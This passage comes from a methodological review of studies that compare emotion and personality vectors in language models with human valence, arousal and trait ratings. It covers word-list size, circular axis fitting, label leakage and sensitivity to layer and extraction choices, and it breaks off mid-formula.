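| Meaning and immediate record | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Meaning and memory | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate record and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The students who chose one trait reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern. The pattern disappeared among those who rated all eight, because word meaning was already shaping their judgements as they read. Romer and Revelle argued that this is unavoidable, since behaviour has no label until an observer gives it one, and the labels have meanings. They also didn't see it as a defect. Physicists who measured the sides of many rectangles would expect length and width to vary independently, because the two concepts are independent, and would suspect their instruments if the measurements were correlated.

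The experiment shows that a method of recording can make memory look distorted. It can't show that traits organise real behaviour, because it had only eight observers, the invented people were designed to behave consistently, and most of the sentences gave the observers a trait adjective. Observers who read that Rick was self-confident were responding to the meaning of that word as much as to information about Rick.

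The kind of word also affects how closely ratings follow meaning. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade (1985) asked 225 students to imagine a person in a situation, such as a typical introvert at an ice hockey match, and rate how likely that person was to do or be various things. Thirty other students judged how similar the terms were in meaning. Similarity in meaning correlated with how strongly the ratings were related, at an average of 0.83 for six trait adjectives, including "reserved" and "lively", but only 0.24 for ten verbs, including "joke", "smoke" and "disagree". Semin and Greenslade concluded that the effect comes from the function of trait adjectives, which is to interpret a person, and not from a general weakness of human memory. Ratings on trait adjectives still depend heavily on meaning, and most trait studies of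 language models use these adjectives.

The best evidence that traits are more than words is that they predict what people do and what happens to them. Romer and Revelle cite Epstein's 1979 finding that people's behaviour looks stable once researchers average over enough occasions. In 2019, Christopher Soto tried to replicate 78 published links between the Big Five and life outcomes, and about 87 percent of the attempts succeeded. Word meaning alone doesn't explain why people's scores should predict their life outcomes. But these results support individual trait scores more directly than the arrangement of the traits. Extraversion could predict how many friends someone has even if raters overstate how closely talkativeness and cheerfulness go together.

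### Predicting the answers from the questions

Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues (2014) used language-processing algorithms to calculate how similar in meaning the items were in established surveys on leadership, motivation and work outcomes. The algorithms had no access to anyone's answers, but the similarities they calculated explained 60 to 86 percent of the variance in how employees' answers to different items correlated. People who agree with one question will agree with another that asks nearly the same thing, so researchers can "discover" a relation that was already present in a survey's wording.

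The algorithms predicted answers to a personality test much less well than answers to the other surveys. This counts against the idea that the structure of personality questionnaires is purely semantic, but it might also reflect the algorithms of the time, which could miss a connection in meaning that any reader would see. The result for the other surveys is still hard to dismiss. It matters for language models because a program with no job, manager or motivation recovered most of the structure of employees' answers about all three.

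### Feelings or words?

In *Feelings or Words?*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett used differences between people to try to separate what they feel from how they understand emotion words. Some people report feeling sad, anxious and angry all at once, as if each word just meant "bad", while others distinguish between the three. These people may have different feelings, or they may understand the words differently.

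Barrett measured each person's use of valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation) in two ways. First, participants judged how similar 16 emotion terms were, pair by pair, and a scaling procedure estimated how much weight each person gave to valence and to arousal. Second, participants rated their current feelings many times, including three times a day for 60 days in the first study. Barrett calculated how strongly each pair of feelings correlated in a person's reports, and how much of this was explained by the words' similarity in valence or arousal. If reports of feelings merely reflect a person's understanding of the words, the two measures should agree closely.

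| Study | Participants | Correlation for valence | Correlation for arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| 2 | 118 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| 3 | 85 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

The second study added reactions to photographs, such as puppies and an aimed gun. The third added staged experiences, including one in which a stranger bumped into the participant in a corridor and swore. The correlations were small and mostly not significant for valence, but larger for arousal. In the second study, a person's understanding of the words predicted their emphasis on arousal about as well as a second set of their own reports did. Barrett concluded that reports of feelings, especially of arousal, are partly but not entirely about words. Barrett (1996) had similarly concluded that social desirability affects people's mood ratings without determining them.

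This evidence has two limits. First, as Barrett acknowledged, no instrument measures a feeling independently of what the person reports, so the argument works by eliminating alternatives. Second, correlating differences between people can't detect an influence that is the same for everyone. If all the participants understood "sad" and "anxious" in the same way, that shared understanding could shape everyone's reports without showing up in the table.

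Barrett also found that people on average gave more weight to arousal than to valence when judging words, but emphasised valence more when reporting feelings. Valence also comes first in Claude's emotion vectors, but this order is poor evidence of anything like feeling, because Hollowell cites earlier work in which valence was among the leading components of simple word vectors and arousal was not.

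### Disputes over the shape of the pattern

Psychologists also disagree about which human pattern a model should match. The textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* explains that Russell treats valence and activation as the underlying dimensions of emotion, while David Watson and Auke Tellegen (1985) start from positive affect and negative affect. Their axes are rotated about 45 degrees from Russell's, so high positive affect is close to excitement and high negative affect is close to distress. Russell had already pointed out that either pair of axes can describe the same circle of emotions, and he regarded the two pairs as complementary.

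If emotion words are spread evenly around a circle, an axis halfway between valence and arousal correlates with both at 0.71. A component that correlates with valence norms at 0.7 could therefore be a noisy valence axis or a perfect positive-affect axis. Its correlation with arousal should be near zero in the first case and about 0.7 in the second, which is why the near-zero cross-correlations in Gemma matter.

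Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are. Before Russell, most researchers who factor-analysed mood reports found between six and twelve separate factors, such as anger and elation. Russell blamed this partly on the rating formats. Five components extracted from the 1980 mood reports included separate ones for anger and alarm, but a second analysis showed that the five were related and could be arranged in two dimensions. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2017) collected people's reactions to 2,185 short videos and found 27 distinct varieties of reported emotion, including awe, nostalgia and craving, with gradual transitions between them. Category names captured the reports better than valence and arousal did. By that standard, a model could reproduce the circumplex and still miss most of the distinctions people make.

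Constructionists go further and question whether emotion categories exist apart from our concepts. Barrett noted that decades of research had found no distinct bodily signature for anger, sadness or fear, and no facial movement that reliably goes with each. On this view, people feel pleasure or displeasure and some degree of activation, and use learned concepts to turn these feelings into an emotion. Russell argued for an early version of this idea in his 1980 paper. He proposed that people interpret their own state with the same mental map they use to read faces and understand emotion words, so the map has already organised an emotion when they experience it. Supporters of basic emotions, in the tradition of Paul Ekman, hold instead that anger and fear are distinct by nature.

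If the constructionists are right, reports of feelings and judgements of words should have similar structures, and it matters less for people which of the two the circumplex describes. The distinction still matters for language models, because a model could learn the concepts from text without having any pleasure or activation for them to organise.

### What a model can share with people

In Geng and colleagues' study, for example, the human pattern measures people's impressions of fictional characters. The data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated characters, such as Severus Snape from *Harry Potter*, on scales like cowardly–brave. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how strongly each of 385 traits goes with every other, and they built a corresponding table from the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The two tables correlate at 0.77.

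When the researchers split the volunteers into random halves, the tables from the two halves correlated at 0.998. Such high consistency doesn't show that the ratings track behaviour, because a fictional character like Snape has no behaviour outside the story. We would expect the same result if millions of people share the same assumptions about which traits go together. Geng and colleagues describe the reference as the shared structure of human impressions, not as anyone's true dispositions.

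A language model can learn the human pattern by reading many descriptions of people who are kind and patient, or frightened and tense. A model without a personality or feelings could therefore match word norms or impressions of characters as well as a model that had them.

The match can still be a true and useful fact about the model's concepts. People use their map of emotions to interpret a tone of voice or a hint, and to predict how someone will react. If a model has a similar map, it may generalise in similar ways, for instance by treating an irritated user more like an angry one than a bored one. This prediction can be tested whether or not the model itself can be irritated.

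A researcher who wants to show more than word meaning needs a reference in which the pattern in word meanings differs from the pattern in people's lives. In Russell's data, pleasure and arousal are unrelated across words but correlated across people's days. At Newcomb's summer camp, loudness and talking at the table went together in memory but hardly at all in the records. A model that matched the daily data in the first case and the camp records in the second would have learned something about how people live that the meanings of the words don't supply. Even then, it could have learned this from descriptions of people's lives. The usual comparison with the 1977 norms supports only the narrower claim that the model's emotion vectors are arranged much as people arrange the meanings of emotion words.

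## Choosing the concept words and the reference ratings

Whether a model's emotion vectors line up with human ratings depends partly on which words the researcher picks and who supplies the ratings. With a short enough list of words, even random numbers can seem to show valence and arousal. An axis fitted to a set of ratings will also agree with them to some degree, whatever the network does.

### Short lists leave few dimensions

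Subtracting the average from a set of vectors makes them add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the others. A set of k vectors therefore has at most k − 1 principal components, even if each vector contains thousands of numbers. Four emotion vectors have at most three components, and because these are ordered by how much variance they explain, the first two must account for at least two thirds of the total.

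Taking the four emotions from the corners of the circumplex makes this worse. There are only three ways to split joy, calm, fear and gloom into two pairs:

- joy and calm against fear and gloom, which is valence
- joy and fear against calm and gloom, which is arousal
- joy and gloom against calm and fear, which has no common name

If a network represents the four emotions by perpendicular directions of equal length, every pair is equally similar. Each of the three contrasts then accounts for one third of the variance, so valence and arousal together account for two thirds. High correlations with human ratings can also arise by chance. If the four vectors are random, the correlation between the first component and valence, ignoring its sign, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so it will exceed 0.8 one time in five.

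The risk shrinks quickly as the list grows:

| Emotions | Most components possible | Smallest possible share of the first two | Correlation that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 67% | 0.95 |
| 6 | 5 | 40% | 0.81 |
| 27 | 26 | 8% | 0.38 |
| 171 | 170 | 1% | 0.15 |

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that people tend to trust a large correlation from a small sample because it is large. In their simulations of unrelated variables, false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and about 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

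Recent studies still use very short lists. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) from three models that process both images and text. The first two components accounted for 55 to 75 percent of the variance, depending on the model and the stories or pictures used. With only six vectors, the first two components must account for at least 40 percent, so these results exceed the minimum by 15 to 35 percentage points. In Claude's map of 171 emotions, the first two components account for 41 percent, nearly all of it above the much lower minimum for 171 vectors.

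Xing and colleagues found that agreement with human valence ratings was fairly stable across sources of stories and pictures, while agreement on arousal varied more. But happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, so the valence result may depend on that one emotion. Llama 3.1 produced a set of valence scores for these emotions for another study. A component that gave happiness one value and the other five emotions a single lower value would correlate with those scores at 0.96, even though it would contain no information about whether sadness is more unpleasant than surprise.

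### The list is part of the picture

The choice of words affects the map even when the list is long. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the listed words differ most, so adding twenty words for fear gives more weight to whatever separates fear from everything else. The extra words also shift the average, which is the centre of the plot.

Hollowell tested one such effect on Gemma's first component, where 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant side. This does not seem to reflect a negative bias in the model, because Gemma did not place emotions lower than their human valence ratings predicted. Hollowell took the ratings from the NRC-VAD lexicon, a larger and newer set of human norms that covers 161 of the words, and used a regression to predict each emotion's position. The median gap between actual and predicted positions was 0.05 standard deviations, towards the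 pleasant side. The ratings alone predicted that 101 of the 161 emotions would fall on the unpleasant side, but only 88 did.

Hollowell concluded that the negative tilt comes from the word list, not from Gemma. The test could detect only uneven shifts, such as Gemma placing a few emotions much too low, because subtracting the average of all the emotions had already removed any shift that affected them equally. But because of the same subtraction, the plot couldn't have shown an equal negative shift across all emotions either.

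### Fitting the axes to the ratings

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, by Lihao Sun and colleagues, used 27 emotion labels and fitted its axes to ratings of them. The emotion vectors came from GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people had labelled with emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations at the last token of the matching comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. For the ratings, they asked the model to score each label for valence and arousal from −1 to 1, and averaged its answers over three versions of the question.

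They then extracted the principal components of the 27 vectors and used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, to find the mix of components that best matched the valence ratings. They did the same for arousal and made the two axes perpendicular. Projected onto these axes, the emotion vectors formed a rough circle, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief.

The regression accounts for part of this agreement. Even if the 27 ratings were random numbers, an ordinary regression on 10 components would match them with a correlation of about 0.62, and one on 20 components would reach about 0.88. The ridge penalty lowers these figures by an amount that depends on its strength. The correlation of 0.87 that Sun and colleagues report for arousal in Llama 3.1 comes from the same 27 ratings that defined the axis, so it measures how well the regression fits those ratings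 and doesn't test a prediction.

The circle has the same weakness. If the positions on the axes closely match the ratings, the plot largely reproduces the ratings, including their shape. Sun and colleagues partly grant this, noting that the regression "by construction" finds directions that align with how the model rates 27 words. They add that this does not strictly guarantee a circle, because the vectors come from passages of text and not from the labels. That is true, since the regression could have fitted badly, but the better it fits, the less the plot can add to the ratings.

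It is also unclear how circular the arrangement is. Sun and colleagues divide the average distance from the centre of the fitted circle by the standard deviation of those distances, so a perfect ring would have an infinite score. The three models score 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83.

The choice of labels makes a high valence correlation easy to reach. None of Llama's valence ratings fall between −0.30 and 0.50, so the 27 labels form two separate groups, 13 pleasant and 14 unpleasant. An axis that only sorted the labels into these two groups would correlate with the ratings at 0.98, slightly more than the 0.97 of the fitted axis. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn about correlations that come from clusters like these. The labels also include few calm emotions, so the lower part of the circle is represented by only a handful of them. Llama rated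 only disappointment and sadness below zero on arousal, and even relief scored exactly zero.

Two of the study's results don't depend on the fitting. First, the leading component alone correlates with the valence ratings at up to 0.89, even though principal component analysis never used those ratings. Because the labels fall into two groups, we can conclude less from this about finer differences, but the model's vectors clearly separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions.

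The second result is a better test. Sun and colleagues took 44,728 English words with human ratings in the NRC-VAD lexicon, computed an activation for each word, and projected it onto the axes they had fitted to the 27 labels. The correlation with human ratings was up to 0.71 for the valence axis and up to 0.23 for the arousal axis, so the axes explain at most about 50 percent of the variance in valence ratings and 5 percent in arousal ratings. Both correlations are highly statistically significant, but with this many words a correlation of 0.04 would be too.

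The valence axis thus applies well beyond the labels that defined it, while the arousal axis mostly doesn't. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human raters also judged words without context. The 27 labels may also include too few calm ones to define a good arousal axis. They also found that steering along the axes changes the model's behaviour, which is evidence about whether the model uses the axes, not about how well they match human ratings.

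### Why arousal appears in one study and not in another

Sun and colleagues found no single component that correlated with arousal above 0.54, whereas the second component of Hollowell's map of Gemma reached 0.67. To test whether the number of emotions could explain the difference, Hollowell drew random sets of 27 emotions from the 171 and repeated the analysis on each. In two thirds of the sets, arousal no longer fell on the second component. The median correlation dropped to 0.43, and the middle half of the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.65.

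Other explanations did less well. The correlation on the full list was still 0.62 without the neutral-text step, and it was 0.64 with the NRC-VAD norms used by Sun and colleagues. When Hollowell fitted an arousal axis to several components at once, as Sun and colleagues had, the correlation rose to 0.89, close to their 0.87.

Arousal can easily stop lining up with a given component because Gemma's second and third components are almost the same size, with 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance, so a small change in the word list can swap or rotate them. The best mixture of the two correlates with arousal at 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the second alone. Dropping words from the list changes which component, if any, lines up with arousal, but it doesn't remove arousal from the remaining vectors, because the distances between them stay the same.

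The same thing happened when Hollowell fitted the components only to the 45 words that have ratings in the 1977 norms. The 0.67 correlation therefore depends on fitting the components to all 171 emotions and then looking up the rated ones. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, both for this reason and because the correlation is unstable in earlier layers.

List length is enough to produce a gap this large, but it may not be the only cause. The two studies also used different models and texts, and a random 27 of the 171 words will usually include more calm emotions than GoEmotions does. A closer test would use the words among the 171 that best match the GoEmotions labels.

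### Whose ratings to use

Comparing a model's vectors with its own ratings tests something different from comparing them with human ratings. If a model rates anger as unpleasant and its anger vector lies at the unpleasant end of an axis, its ratings and activations agree, but both may differ from what people think. Sun and colleagues call this agreement internal coherence. To compare the vectors with human ratings, they refit the axes to NRC-VAD ratings of the same labels. The valence correlation stayed at 0.97. The arousal correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.95 in Llama, and by 0.04 and 0.06 in the two Qwen models.

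The valence axes from the two sets of ratings were closely aligned, with cosine similarities above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal, Sun and colleagues report only that the similarity stayed above 0.65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees. So the source of the ratings has little effect on the direction of the valence axis but may change the arousal axis considerably. The new correlations again measure how well the axes fit the labels that defined them. The same problem arises in trait studies when a language model writes the trait scores.

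Human norms also differ. Hollowell compared the second component of Gemma's full map with three published sets of arousal ratings. The correlations were 0.67 with the 1977 norms, 0.50 with Warriner and colleagues' 2013 norms, and 0.64 with NRC-VAD. The vectors were the same each time, but the variance they share with human arousal ratings ranges from 25 to 45 percent. The spread may come partly from the words each set covers and partly from how people gave the ratings. All three results support some link with arousal, but a researcher who tried all three sets and reported only the highest correlation would overstate it.

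The 1977 norms give the highest figure, but Hollowell chose them for the replication because the Claude study had used them, not because of the high figure. They come from a single population half a century ago, so there is no particular reason to treat them as the right standard.

### Labels that carry valence without naming it

An analysis can be given the answer indirectly, even without valence or arousal ratings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, conclude that valence and arousal underlie the emotion spaces of two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They began with 26 emotion categories, such as awe, nostalgia and disgust, and collected the words people associate with each one, 9,215 in English and 6,780 in Chinese. They described each word with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a long list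 of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Next, they compressed these thousands of features into three dimensions with a method called CEBRA-Behaviour. Each dimension correlated significantly with human ratings of both valence and arousal.

*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA, a method for finding low-dimensional structure in recordings of brain activity. CEBRA trains a neural network to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart, and the researcher decides what counts as similar. CEBRA-Time treats moments close in time as similar, while CEBRA-Behaviour uses labels supplied by the researcher, which help shape the resulting map.

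Wu and colleagues gave CEBRA the emotion categories but not the valence and arousal ratings, so the correlations are not directly circular. They still depend on the labels, however, because a word that people associate with joy and not with disgust is probably pleasant. CEBRA is trained to produce a map that groups the joy words in one place and the disgust words in another, and such a map already contains a good deal of information about valence.

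The significance test does little to exclude this explanation. Wu and colleagues computed the English correlations over 7,178 words, all of which had also trained the map. With that many words, a correlation of about 0.05 is significant at the level they report. However, the labels encourage the words to form 26 groups. If CEBRA placed 26 tight groups at random, their positions along any one dimension would typically correlate with their average valence at around 0.2, in either direction. Differences between words within a group would weaken this correlation, but it could easily remain significant. Makin and Orban de Xivry call the mistake of treating such grouped words as independent observations inflating the units of analysis. All three dimensions also correlate with both ratings, which doesn't help the case for two separate axes.

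Schneider and colleagues show how to control for the influence of labels. They analysed existing recordings from a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, made as the rat ran along a 1.6-metre track. When they built a map of the neural activity using the rat's position and direction as labels, they could read its position from the map with a median error of 5.8 centimetres. With shuffled labels, the error was 44.7 centimetres. CEBRA-Time, which used no position labels, also produced a map that resembled the track, so the structure did not depend on those labels.

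Shuffling alone would be a weak control for the emotion study. Shuffled categories no longer carry information about valence, so the correlation should fall even if the model's features contributed nothing to the original result. A better test would train CEBRA on some of the words and compute the correlations on others, ideally leaving whole categories out of training. If CEBRA were trained without any joy labels and still placed the joy words near excitement and far from disgust, that order would have to come from the model's features or from the other categories. Repeating the analysis with meaningless features would distinguish between these two explanations.

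Wu and colleagues also ran a more independent test. They trained a separate predictor to estimate human valence and arousal ratings from the features, using 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words, and tested it on words it had not seen. It predicted valence better than arousal. It also worked when trained in one language and tested in the other, though less well. Using only the features activated by emotion words in both languages worked about as well as using the full set. These results are good evidence that the ratings can be decoded from the features, but weak evidence that valence and arousal are the main axes of the space, because the predictor was trained on the ratings.

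Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that this kind of circular reasoning, which presents existing knowledge as a new discovery, has affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies in a decade. Rubinov proposes building the existing knowledge into a benchmark and testing whether the new result goes beyond it. For the emotion map, a simple benchmark would predict each word's valence from the average valence of its category. The three dimensions would have to do better than this benchmark to show that the model adds anything to the labels.

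### Decisions to make before looking at the results

Researchers should choose the words before they see any vectors, and include enough from every part of the circumplex. The list should have calm and mildly pleasant words as well as terror and joy, and some words near neutral, so that two distant groups can't produce the whole correlation. Studies that compare models should also use the same list for every model. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used the same 21 emotions for all twelve models, so differences between the models' maps can't come from the words. Similarities between the maps still could, and only testing a second list would show whether they do.

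The researcher should choose the norms equally early, along with a rule for which component should match which rating. Hollowell also decided in advance which end of each component would count as positive, by naming emotions that should fall there. The researcher can use other norms as a check, as long as they report the results for every set.

The ratings that define an axis can't also test it. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe circular analysis as using the same data first to choose what to measure and then to draw conclusions about it. This can happen without regression. At each layer of their models, van der Ben and colleagues identified the valence direction by its correlation with human valence ratings. That was reasonable because they wanted to see whether the direction stays the same from layer to layer. But because the correlation was used to select the direction, it would overstate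 the evidence that the model has one.

With only a few dozen emotions, a researcher can leave out one at a time, fit the axis to the others and predict where the missing one will fall. Xing and colleagues did this to compare vectors from text with vectors from images, fitting a rotation to five emotions and applying it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, all 27 comparisons beat the threshold they had set by shuffling.

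If holding emotions out isn't practical, the researcher can fit shuffled ratings in the same way and compare the results. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Choi and Weber built a two-dimensional map without using human ratings, then rotated and scaled it to match published norms as closely as possible. They repeated the matching with shuffled emotion labels. The real labels fitted significantly better at 36 of 42 layers in one model and 17 of 32 in another. Rotation and scaling can't explain the difference, because both were also allowed for the shuffled labels. The norms covered only 17 of the study's 28 categories, so this comparison doesn't test the other 11.

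Finally, a study that reports a correlation for the full word list should also report it for subsets. The median and range of the correlation across random subsets of several sizes show how much the result depends on the number of words. Separate correlations for the pleasant and the unpleasant words show whether the axis tracks degrees of valence or only separates good from bad. If removing one group of near-synonyms, such as the words for fear, moves arousal from the second component to another, the study can still report that the vectors encode arousal, but not that arousal is their second axis.

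## Changing the texts, the model and the extraction procedure

Besides choosing the word list and the ratings, a researcher mapping emotion vectors decides who writes the stories, which model processes them, which layer to use and how to turn activations into vectors. If the arrangement of the vectors is a property of the model, it should stay much the same when the researcher changes these choices in ways unrelated to emotion. If it does change, the researcher can identify which choice was responsible only by changing one at a time.

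### Two models and two sets of stories

Most studies use one set of stories, so they can't separate the model's contribution from that of the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. Both models then read both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings that each combination of model and story set reached at any layer.

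| Model reading | Stories written by | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence correlation is high in all four rows. For arousal, switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's raises the correlation by 0.28 in one model and 0.20 in the other. Switching models on the same stories changes it by only 0.04, up in one case and down in the other. The difference in arousal therefore comes from the stories rather than the model.

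Apertus-8B does much worse on its own stories than on Gemma's, so the crossed design also rules out the explanation that a model represents arousal best in its own writing. If each model had read only its own stories, the arousal correlations would have been 0.17 for Apertus and 0.41 for Gemma, and a reader could easily have concluded that Gemma represents arousal and Apertus doesn't.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but they left this for later work. The neutral texts could also explain the difference. Each set of stories came with 40 of them, written by the same model, and the researchers used them to remove directions unrelated to emotion. This step may have removed more of the arousal axis in one case than in the other. The correlations also cover only the second component, so arousal could have moved to the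 third component in the vectors from Apertus's stories instead of disappearing.

Each figure is also the strongest correlation from 31 to 40 layers. If that many correlations were independent, the strongest would typically reach about 0.18 by chance with 171 emotions. Neighbouring layers are closely related, so the real chance level is lower, but 0.17 and 0.21 are still weak evidence of any arousal axis on the second component. Chance can't explain 0.41 and 0.45, or any of the valence results.

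The valence correlation peaks at very different depths in the two models. In Apertus-8B, it stays near zero through the first half of the network, then climbs above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories. With Apertus's stories, it falls almost to zero by layer 18 and recovers only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A researcher using those stories who looked only at the layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma-4-E4B, as the Claude study did with its model, would have found hardly any valence axis.

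Van der Ben and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers. The emotions keep much the same arrangement, but valence no longer lines up with the first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Researchers who report only that component would mistake this change for a loss of valence information.

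### The Claude procedure on Gemma

Hollowell replicated the Claude study on a different model and kept almost everything else the same, including the word list, story prompt, vector calculation and human ratings. The main results came from layer 31 of 46, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200. In a check of 300 of them, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion.

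Hollowell also avoided adjusting the procedure to make Gemma look more like Claude, which would have made any agreement less informative.

The first component covers 26.7 percent of the variance in Gemma, almost the same share as in Claude. The correlations with human ratings, 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, are within sampling error of Claude's. Hollowell also sorted Gemma's vectors into ten groups and compared them with Claude's published groups. The average agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groups. Sortings of Gemma's own vectors from different random starts agreed with each other about as well, at 0.69 on average. So the groups replicate, but their exact boundaries aren't stable even within one model.

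Gemma and Claude come from different companies, and this Gemma is a base model, trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. The agreement between their maps therefore makes it unlikely that the map is a product of assistant training. Any difference between the maps would be hard to explain, however, because the models differ in developer, design and type of training.

Both models also read stories by the same writer. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Hollowell gave the same stories to six Gemma 2 models, a base version and an instruction-tuned version at each of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Using about four fifths of the emotions, Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single rescaling to map one model's vectors onto another's, then applied this map to the remaining emotions.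 In the mapping from the smallest base model to the largest, every predicted vector was closer to the correct emotion's vector than to that of any of the other 170 emotions.

The models may well share an arrangement, but success at this task isn't enough to show that their layers produce it. When Hollowell split the story topics in half, so that the two models in each comparison read about different situations, the prediction still worked well. But so did matching emotions by the words in their stories, with no neural network. Word counts from one half of the topics picked out the right emotion in the other half about 88 percent of the time.

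### Arousal changes from layer to layer

Hollowell's first study also repeated the analysis at each of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers. The valence correlation is around 0.5 in the early layers, settles above 0.7 from about layer 27, and drops near the end. The arousal correlation is much less steady. On the second component, it is −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It stays positive from layer 27, reaching 0.67 at layer 31 and 0.74 at layer 38.

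Hollowell used the same sign convention at every layer, so the changes show that the second component isn't the same axis throughout the network. In the first 27 layers, arousal aligns more closely with the first or third component than with the second.

Looking at a single component can miss structure that is in the vectors. At layer 26, the second component's correlation with arousal is only 0.41 in absolute value, but the best mixture of the second and third components reaches 0.71. Fitting a mixture of two components to 45 ratings would give about 0.2 by chance, so the fitting can't account for most of the 0.71. Arousal is already in the vectors at layer 26, mostly on the third component, and the second component begins to track it reliably one layer later.

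Because of this instability and the effect of shortening the word list, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, even though its correlation at the chosen layer almost exactly matched Claude's. Valence was stable in both respects.

The verdict doesn't show that Gemma differs from Claude, where arousal is also spread over two components. Sofroniew and colleagues did not report the correlation for every layer, so Claude's arousal axis might be just as unstable.

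The second Hollowell study shows how one layer can change a conclusion about model size. In the six Gemma 2 models, the valence correlation ranges only from 0.71 to 0.78, while the arousal correlation ranges from 0.36 to 0.67. At two-thirds depth, larger models seem to have a clearer arousal axis:

| Gemma 2 version | 2 billion, layer 17 | 2 billion, layer 18 | 27 billion, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
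| Base | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Two-thirds of the smallest model's 26 layers is 17.33, which rounds to 17. Reading the smallest model at layer 17 gives a rise of 0.17 in the arousal correlation between the smallest and largest base models. Reading it at layer 18 instead reduces that rise to 0.01, and reduces the rise between the instruction-tuned models from 0.22 to 0.12.

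Neither increase was statistically significant in the test Hollowell had planned. A more sensitive test, added later, strongly supported both increases at layer 17, but at layer 18 it supported only the increase between the instruction-tuned models. Someone who saw only the small p-value at layer 17 could not have known that the apparent effect in the base models depended on rounding 17.33 to 17 rather than 18. Hollowell had preregistered layer 18 as a check and now recommends scoring arousal over a band of layers.

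### How two procedures can disagree

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* gives an extreme example of how analysis choices can affect results. When the study used the same procedure for every model, the similarity tables for 21 emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 between five model families. Changing the procedure within a single model could reduce the correlation almost to zero.

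The study followed up on *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which compared two ways of collecting activations. In comprehension extraction the model reads a passage about an emotion, and in generation extraction it writes one. The two methods gave very different results, which Jeong attributed to the difference between reading and writing. But for the two largest models, the comparison also changed other things, including how precisely the computer stored the model's numbers.

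The later paper tried to separate these causes in the two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the models wrote in both conditions and the numerical precision stayed the same, but eight details of the procedure changed together:

| Detail | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per emotion | 5 | 1 |
| Texts per prompt | 10 | 1 |
| How the model picks each token | Always the most probable | Partly at random |
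| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Token used | Halfway through the text | The last one |
| Layer used | The middle one | The one that best separates the emotions |
| Chat formatting | On | Off |
| Average subtracted | Neutral texts | All emotions |

The two versions' similarity tables correlated at 0.019 in Mistral and 0.033 in Llama. Both versions fit the description "emotion vectors from generated text", so that description isn't enough to reproduce a result or compare it with others.

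The study did not vary these details one at a time, so it does not show that each one matters a great deal. The amount of text alone could explain much of the disagreement. One version had a single text per emotion. The other nominally had 50, but a model that always picks the most probable token should write the same text every time from the same prompt, so there were probably only five different texts. A vector from one text about an angry person also reflects that person's name, location and problem.

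The effect of such noise can be estimated. If a measurement's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

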